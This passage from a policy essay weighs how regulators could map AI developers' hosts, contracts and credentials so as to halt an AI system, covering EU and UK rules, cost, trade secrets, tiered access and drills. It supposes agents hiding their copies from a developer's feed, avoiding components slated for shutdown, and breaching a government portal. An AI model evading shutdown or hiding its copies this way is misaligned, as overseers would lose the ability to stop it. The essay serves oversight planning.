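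DORA also gives the authorities little direct power to stop a service. They can inspect a critical provider and make recommendations to it. If the provider ignores serious risks, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of its services. A German supervisor could make banks stop using an AI model, but the model would remain available to everyone else.

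### Britain's critical third parties

Under rules that took effect in January 2025, British regulators have stronger powers over suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical third parties. The Treasury can designate a company if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any companies, and urged it to include AI and cloud companies.

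Within a year, a designated company must map the people, technology, buildings and suppliers behind each of its important services. It must also test how it would cope with severe disruption and practise its incident response with some of the financial firms that use it. The regulators can direct it to do or stop doing something, which comes closer than DORA to a power to order a halt. But they may use that power only for financial regulation, so it probably wouldn't cover an AI agent that attacked hospitals.

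The British design is in some ways a better model for AI. Amazon knows far more about its own control plane than the banks that rent from it, so it makes sense for Amazon to map that part and list what its identity service depends on. But a supplier may not know what its customers are doing. Only the payroll company, for example, knows that its agent also has a key to the bank. A map of AI dependencies would need hosts and developers to record what they run, and deployers to record what their agents can do.

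Both regimes are meant to keep services available, and a firm can satisfy their requirements by adding a second supplier or faster failover. Either change makes an AI system harder to halt. A regulator who used the same records to plan a halt would want them to show how to turn off each backup a company added.

### Cost and who should pay it

The most obvious objection to a map is that thousands of companies would fill in forms about agents that never do any harm. DORA covers thousands of financial firms, many of them small, and the trial run suggests that even firms used to regulation find such registers hard to complete.

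An AI map could start with far fewer companies. The largest developers and their hosts must already have much of the information. Anthropic's software, for example, needs data on what is running where to assign work to chips at several clouds. The extra work would be checking the information, adding contacts and credentials, and giving officials a usable version. A small firm whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours could reasonably be exempt.

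For the remaining companies, what an agent can do might be a better test than size, because a small firm can run a capable agent. A firm that lets an agent move money, change other companies' systems or create new credentials could fill in a short entry even if it has only ten employees. This would catch more of the dangerous cases, but a regulator would have to rely on firms to describe their agents honestly and could check only a few.

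### A map that goes out of date

AI companies change their suppliers so often that an annual register would have limited use. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for its lease in Memphis, and either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, the price was about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and neither side could give notice before January 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). A register of Anthropic's contracts at the end of 2025 would have been no help on 3 September 2026, because the lease did not exist when the register was compiled.

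Automatic updates would help keep the map current. Contracts change every few months, model versions every few weeks, and the locations of individual copies perhaps every minute. Sending a regulator a new file each minute would make little sense, so the map could hold slow-changing information, such as contacts and contracts, and officials could query the developer's own software for a model's current location when they need it.

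If an agent took control of the program that assigns work to hosts, it could leave its own copies out of the developer's automatic feed. Officials could check the feed against the hosts' records of which machines the developer is renting. The two would rarely match exactly, since a customer can rent machines that sit idle, but a few hundred busy machines missing from the feed would justify an inquiry.

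The feed could also be unavailable when officials need it, as Google's status page and Amazon's support system were during the 2025 outages. A regulator would want a recent copy of the map stored outside the systems of every host on it, even if only as a printed list in a safe. A day-old list of phone numbers would still be useful in most emergencies.

### Trade secrets

Developers have good commercial reasons to keep details about their suppliers private. A cloud company that knew exactly how much work Anthropic ran on each rival's cloud could use that in price negotiations. SpaceX left its agreements with Anthropic out of the contracts it filed publicly, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX justified this by citing the 90-day exit.

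An official doesn't need most of the valuable secrets to halt a system. The official needs to know that Anthropic uses a certain building, whom to call there and how to identify Anthropic's machines, but not what Anthropic pays or how many more chips it has ordered. A map without prices and future plans would be less interesting to competitors. The regulator could also let each host see only its own entries.

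Some of the remaining information would still be sensitive, especially which unreleased models a developer is running. Leaving those models out would create the same gap as in the AI Kill Switch Act. A developer could list them under code names and keep the key in-house, as long as staff could match a code name to a running model at any hour. The objection therefore seems to support a shorter, strictly confidential map rather than no map at all.

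### A guide for attackers

The strongest worry is that the map would be just as useful to someone who wanted to break an AI service. A criminal who learned that {I} is a minimal cut set would know to attack the identity service. An agent trying to avoid being halted would learn which components people planned to switch off, and could arrange not to need them. Government systems are not a safe place to keep the map either, since an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal.

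One reply is that much of the information is already public. In November 2026, an environmental group analysed Anthropic's computing commitments to estimate its carbon emissions, and Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) links to an online map of those commitments. Company announcements and filings reveal many of the hosts. This reply works for buildings, which are too large to hide, but not for identity services, failover rules and emergency contacts, which outsiders mostly can't find out and an attacker would value more.

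Tiered access is a better answer. Many officials could see which companies host a service and whom to call, and somebody who stole this first tier would learn little more than a determined journalist could find out. Only a small team would see control-plane dependencies and failover rules. Each host could keep the most detailed part itself and use it when an order arrived. The map should never contain credentials. It need only record, for example, that an agent has a key to the payroll database and that a named team can cancel it.

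Restricting access slows down a halt when the person on duty at 1 AM lacks permission. To reduce this delay, a regulator could keep two people on call who can open the second tier together, and it could record every use. If an agent can drain accounts in minutes, even that might take too long, and officials would have to act on the first tier alone.

### Drills

Drills are probably the best way to find out whether a map is right, because they make the company use it. The easiest drill is to call every emergency contact at night and ask what they would do if the order were real. A regulator could do this for a few dozen companies in one night. The calls would reveal wrong numbers, staff who had left, and people who had never been told they were the contact.

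In a fuller drill, staff would remove one model from one host on a quiet day, time the removal, and watch whether the work reappeared somewhere not on the map. In the payroll example, stopping A and B for five minutes would reveal the copy on host C only if that copy was answering requests. To find an idle copy, the company would also have to search its bills and its hosts' records for machines that nobody could explain.

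Customers could take part by practising with a replacement. Ticong suggests that companies temporarily remove their main AI model from a task and see whether employees can finish the task with another model, without waiting for new permissions or for engineers to reconnect their tools. A hospital that had done this could tell a regulator how long it could safely manage without a model. With tested figures for critical users instead of guesses, officials might be less afraid to order a halt.

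A drill at a company with millions of customers could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, as Cloudflare's use of its kill switch did in December 2025. Drills could reasonably begin with phone calls, move on to an internal test like the one OpenAI was running in June, and stop part of a public service only after those had worked. The map should record the most realistic drill that the company has passed, because a promptly answered phone call is little evidence that anyone can stop the machines.
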